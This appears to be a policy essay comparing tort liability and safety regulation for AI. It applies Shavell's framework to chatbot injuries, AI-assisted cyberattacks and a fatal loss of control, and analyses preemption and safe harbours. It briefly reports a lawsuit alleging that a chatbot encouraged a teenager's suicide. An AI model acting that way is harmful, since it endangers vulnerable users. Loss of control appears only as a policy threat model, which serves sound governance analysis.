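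People must also apply to the vaccine fund before they can sue a manufacturer, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot sue at all on the ground that a vaccine should have had a safer design. Manufacturers still need FDA approval before they can sell a vaccine, so vaccine safety does not depend on lawsuits. If Congress gave AI developers the same protection from lawsuits without requiring approval for their products, the fund would compensate victims, but developers would have less reason to prevent further harm.

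No such fund could cover a catastrophe that killed everyone. The million users of the $10,000 technology could pay $1,000 each into a fund and fully insure each other against 100 separate deaths. If the risk were instead that all of them would die at once, the $1 billion would almost certainly go unused, and if they did die, no one would be left to claim it.

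## Liability and regulation compared

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a law journal in 1984) sets out the standard four-factor method for choosing between lawsuits and public rules.

1. Who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves decisions about care to the company, which is an advantage if the company understands the danger and the cost of reducing it better than officials do.
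2. Whether the injurer can pay. If it can't, the threat of damages is too weak.
3. Whether anybody is likely to sue. Victims may not if the harm is thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace.
4. What each system costs to run. Courts cost money only after harm has occurred, while inspectors have to check careful companies too. But lawsuits are expensive once they begin. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, cites estimates that they consume a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

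Cutting down a garden tree suits liability on all four counts. The owner can see where the tree might fall and can probably pay for a broken fence, the neighbour will certainly complain, and requiring a permit for every tree would cost more than an occasional lawsuit. Air pollution suits regulation, because each person who breathes it may suffer too little to sue and may not know which factory to blame. Shavell concluded that societies had mostly chosen sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating serious dangers to health and the environment.

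### Three kinds of AI harm

AI can cause harms at both ends of this range.

| | A chatbot harms its user | Criminals use AI in a cyberattack that costs $5 trillion | Loss of control that nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The developer | The developer about its model, security agencies about attackers | The developer, though nobody knows much |
| Can the developer pay? | Usually | Only a fraction | No |
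| Will anybody sue? | Often | Only if investigators trace the attack to the model | No |
| Which costs less to run? | Liability, since officials cannot review millions of conversations | Probably regulation, since few models are capable enough to need tests | Only regulation can operate |
| Better main control | Liability | Regulation, with liability in support | Regulation |

Injuries caused by chatbots resemble the accidents that courts already handle. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whom a chatbot allegedly encouraged to kill himself. The complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google. Plaintiffs' lawyers have a strong reason to look for such evidence because it can increase damages.

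Liability can deter too little when accidents kill people. In a survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Shavell notes that courts tend to base damages for a death on lost earnings, so they award little for a child. He suggests adding a fine, paid to the state, which would strengthen deterrence without changing what the family receives. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that when death or serious injury makes full compensation impossible, the best policy may combine liability with safety rules.

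The cyberattack is harder for the courts, because victims may be unable to trace it to a model and a developer worth $1 trillion could pay at most a fifth of the damage. Liability could even make the developer more reckless while the case is pending, which Ramakrishnan calls gambling for resurrection. Suppose the developer expects to owe $3 trillion, and a risky new system has a 40 per cent chance of earning it $4 trillion and a 60 per cent chance of doing another $5 trillion of damage. On average, the gamble would lose society $1.4 trillion. But the owners will lose everything if they do nothing, and they will keep $2 trillion if the gamble succeeds.

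Any penalty for a loss of control that nobody survives has to come before the disaster. An agency can fine a developer for skipping a test while the developer is still solvent, block the model, or ask prosecutors to charge executives who defy an order. Shavell points out that regulators may need criminal penalties when a company has too little money for fines to deter it.

### Developers know more than any agency

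The case for regulation gets stronger from left to right across the table, but the developer knows more than the government in every column. Shavell's knowledge factor therefore favours liability even for the disaster where liability cannot work.

Weil expects an agency to set some rules too strictly and others too loosely, and he thinks developers would probably adopt the clearly worthwhile precautions anyway if they expected to pay for the harm. This is a good argument against detailed rules for chatbot injuries, but it fails for extinction, because a developer does not expect to pay anything for that harm.

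LawAI adds that liability can work while people still disagree about the size of the danger, whereas an agency that approves products has to decide which risks are acceptable. This is an advantage in a dispute like the one between Sacks and Amodei. But a court can settle the disagreement only after an accident, and only if the legal system survives it.

Ramakrishnan shares Weil's premise but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Because society depends on developers to discover the dangers of AI, he especially worries that fear of lawsuits will discourage them from looking. In 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging and called for rules that require developers to investigate their risks and let independent parties check that they do.

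Such rules would also change who knows what, which Shavell's framework takes as given. An evaluator inside the company can learn much of what its engineers know. An agency that receives incident reports from every developer may notice a common fault that each of them has seen only once. Shavell allows for this in one version of the model in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), where companies know their own circumstances but only the regulator knows a risk they all share. Regulation can then correct companies that underestimate the danger.

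An agency needs little expertise to check whether a developer followed a procedure, but far more to judge whether a new training method is safe.

### Why the two can work together

Shavell's companion paper also shows why a society might want both controls. A company that faces only liability chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, q is the chance that a victim sues, h is the harm and y is what the company owns. The term min(h, y) means that the company pays the lesser of the harm and what it owns. The company takes too little care if q is below 1 or y is below h. But it still takes more care when it could do more harm, until the harm equals what it owns.

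A regulator who cannot tell how dangerous each company is has to set one standard for all of them. That standard will be too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the most dangerous.

Suppose two companies can each reduce the chance of an accident to 10 per cent by spending $10 million on care, or to 2 per cent by spending $50 million, with the chance always inversely proportional to the spending. An accident would do $100 million of harm at company A and $4.9 billion at company B. Both companies can pay for the harm, but victims sue only one time in four. The last column adds the spending on care to the expected harm.

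| | A spends | B spends | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care | $10m | $70m | $160m |
| Liability alone | $5m | $35m | $200m |
| Best single standard alone | $50m | $50m | $200m |
| Liability and a $10m minimum | $10m | $35m | $195m |

Liability and regulation do equally badly alone, and combining them works slightly better than using either one. Adding liability to regulation lowers the best standard from $50 million to $10 million, because liability already makes the more dangerous company do more than the standard requires.

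If victims sued only one time in 25, company B would spend just $14 million under liability. The best standard would then return to $50 million, and liability would add nothing. A modest legal minimum may be enough for chatbots, because lawsuits push developers to do more than it requires. For loss of control, lawsuits add no such pressure, so the public standard should be much stricter. Laws that mainly make developers follow their own safety plans suit chatbots far better than loss of control.

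### When nobody knows what a court will demand

Economists had usually treated liability and regulation as substitutes. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gave another reason to combine them, which applies even if every victim sues and every company can pay. Under negligence, a company has to guess how much care a court will later consider reasonable. Taking more care reduces its expected costs by making an accident less likely or less severe, and by making a court less likely to hold it liable. The company may take too little care because it counts the reduction in harm only to the extent that it expects to be liable, or too much because extra care might let it escape liability altogether.

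Suppose expected harm is $100 million divided by the company's spending in millions. The ideal amount to spend is then $10 million, which leaves $10 million of expected harm.

- If a court is equally likely to demand $9 million or $11 million, the company spends $11 million, because $2 million more than the lower figure removes all liability.
- If the demand still averages $10 million but ranges very widely (statistically, if it follows an exponential distribution), the company spends only about $8.8 million. Complete safety from lawsuits would cost too much, so it accepts some risk of losing.

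In the second case, a minimum standard of about $3.1 million raises the company's spending to the ideal $10 million. The company was already spending more than the minimum, but the minimum rules out the most lenient courts, so the company now expects its own court to demand more. Kolstad and colleagues find that the best minimum is therefore generally below the ideal level of care. They also warn that a minimum makes matters worse if companies are already too careful.

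In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found a gap in the original proof. The damages a company expects to pay if it loses in court might differ from the average harm, because the same facts could influence both the size of the harm and the court's standard. Ewerhart and Schmitz repaired the proof with mild extra assumptions, which the example here satisfies.

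Frontier AI probably resembles the second case, since courts have had little chance to say what a reasonable developer does. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as their example of a new technology with this problem. But their model leaves out bankruptcy, so it supports a low minimum standard only for harms a developer can pay for. They suggest that regulation alone may be appropriate for a new danger that people suspect is catastrophic, because a successful lawsuit may be very unlikely.

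### Compliance as a defence

American courts normally treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, but a defendant who obeyed the rule can still be found negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that compliance is usually necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. A legislature can change this by making compliance a complete defence.

The best argument for a regulatory compliance defence is predictability. A developer that has followed every rule may still lose a lawsuit if the jury misunderstands the technology, and fear of such mistakes can keep useful products from appearing. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that regulation can encourage useful activity by reducing this uncertainty. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that Covid-19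 vaccines and SpaceX's rocket launches both had limited liability. But vaccines also need federal authorisation and launches need federal licences, so these examples give little support for limiting liability without requiring approval first.

The cost of a complete defence depends on how strict the standard is. If the $10 million minimum in the example became a complete defence, company B would cut its spending from $35 million to $10 million, and the total cost to society would rise from $195 million to $520 million. A legislature that wants to offer this defence should therefore first raise the standard to the level it would choose if nobody could sue.

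That is difficult for AI because the right level changes with each new generation of models. A weaker defence may be safer. For example, a court could presume that a developer that obeyed the rules took reasonable care, unless the victim showed that the developer had hidden test results or ignored a danger it discovered later.

### Preemption

Congress can also protect companies by displacing state law. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and fifty sets of testing rules could be expensive to follow or contradict each other. This is a good reason for a single federal testing standard but a weaker reason to stop people from suing, because companies that sell cars or ladders nationwide already face the tort law of every state.

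Broad preemption also removes the courts as a backup if the federal agency is weak. Van der Merwe and colleagues think an industry would find courts in many states harder to influence than one agency, although companies do lobby states to limit lawsuits.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a useful precedent from drug law, the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from an injured patient's lawsuit. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, had lost part of her arm in 2000 after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's nausea drug by a risky method. The label warned of the danger but did not forbid the method, and a jury awarded her about $7 million. The Court reasoned that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, that manufacturers knew more about their products, and that lawsuits uncovered unknown hazards.

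The Court had ruled the other way on medical devices a year earlier, in *Riegel*, mainly because the statutes were worded differently. The device law displaces state "requirements", and the Court read that word to include duties that people enforce through lawsuits. The law on prescription drugs had no such clause. An AI bill that displaces state requirements could therefore block injured people's claims, even if its supporters only meant to prevent conflicting rules on testing. Congress could avoid this by stating that the law does not displace tort claims.

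### Safe harbours for audited companies

A safe harbour protects a company from certain lawsuits if it meets a condition, such as passing an independent audit. It could help with Ramakrishnan's concern, since a developer would have less reason to fear what an auditor might find. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) goes further, using examples from nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency already reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. If that is right, careful developers should need little extra reward for opening their records. But a developer that has found a serious danger may still prefer not to write it down.

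A safe harbour is only as good as the audit that qualifies a developer for it. If a developer expects lawsuits over chatbot injuries to cost it $500 million a year, protection from them is worth up to that much, so it has a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor. Users would lose their right to compensation in return for an audit that might not have made them any safer.

A safe harbour's protection from lawsuits has no value to a developer in the case of extinction, because the developer would expect no lawsuits afterwards. The protection could still encourage developers to accept audits for ordinary harms, and evaluators could look for catastrophic dangers at the same time. But developers would have no financial reason to accept a stricter audit to cover those dangers.

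Ramakrishnan suggests penalties instead. A developer that injured somebody and had not employed competent independent investigators would owe damages beyond compensation. After certain catastrophes, its directors and officers would also be personally liable. This leaves victims' claims intact and gives executives a reason to want audits even when the company might go bankrupt. Personal liability adds little money, since no executive can pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, but losing a personal fortune may deter someone whom the company's bankruptcy would not. The proposal still depends on a working court after the disaster, and Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability can replace prior regulation.

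### Can either replace the other?

The claim that liability makes approval unnecessary is mostly right for chatbots that harm their users. An agency that had to approve every update would delay many harmless improvements, and a large developer can pay for most injuries. Basic safety rules would still help, especially for children, but they need not require developers to get permission to release each model.

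The claim holds for the cyberattack only up to the amount the developer can pay. Tests can catch a model that makes such an attack much easier, and the public has good reason to want them done before criminals get access to the model. The claim fails for loss of control, although the damages Weil proposes for near misses could help if a near miss came before the catastrophe.

The reverse claim, that approval makes liability unnecessary, is weakest for chatbots. A tester can ask a model about suicide in many ways without discovering how it will treat a lonely teenager after six months of conversation. Lawsuits can reveal that kind of harm after release, as they did with drugs, and they compensate the victims. Sacks objects to an approval process that supersedes product liability, but *Wyeth* shows that a country can require approval and still allow lawsuits.

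Approval would not replace liability for cyberattacks either. A developer might pass every test in March and neglect its security in June, and the prospect of paying even a fifth of the damage would give it a reason to stay careful between inspections. Liability would add nothing to approval in the case of a loss of control that nobody survives. But if a regulator wrongly approved such a system, no court could correct the mistake.
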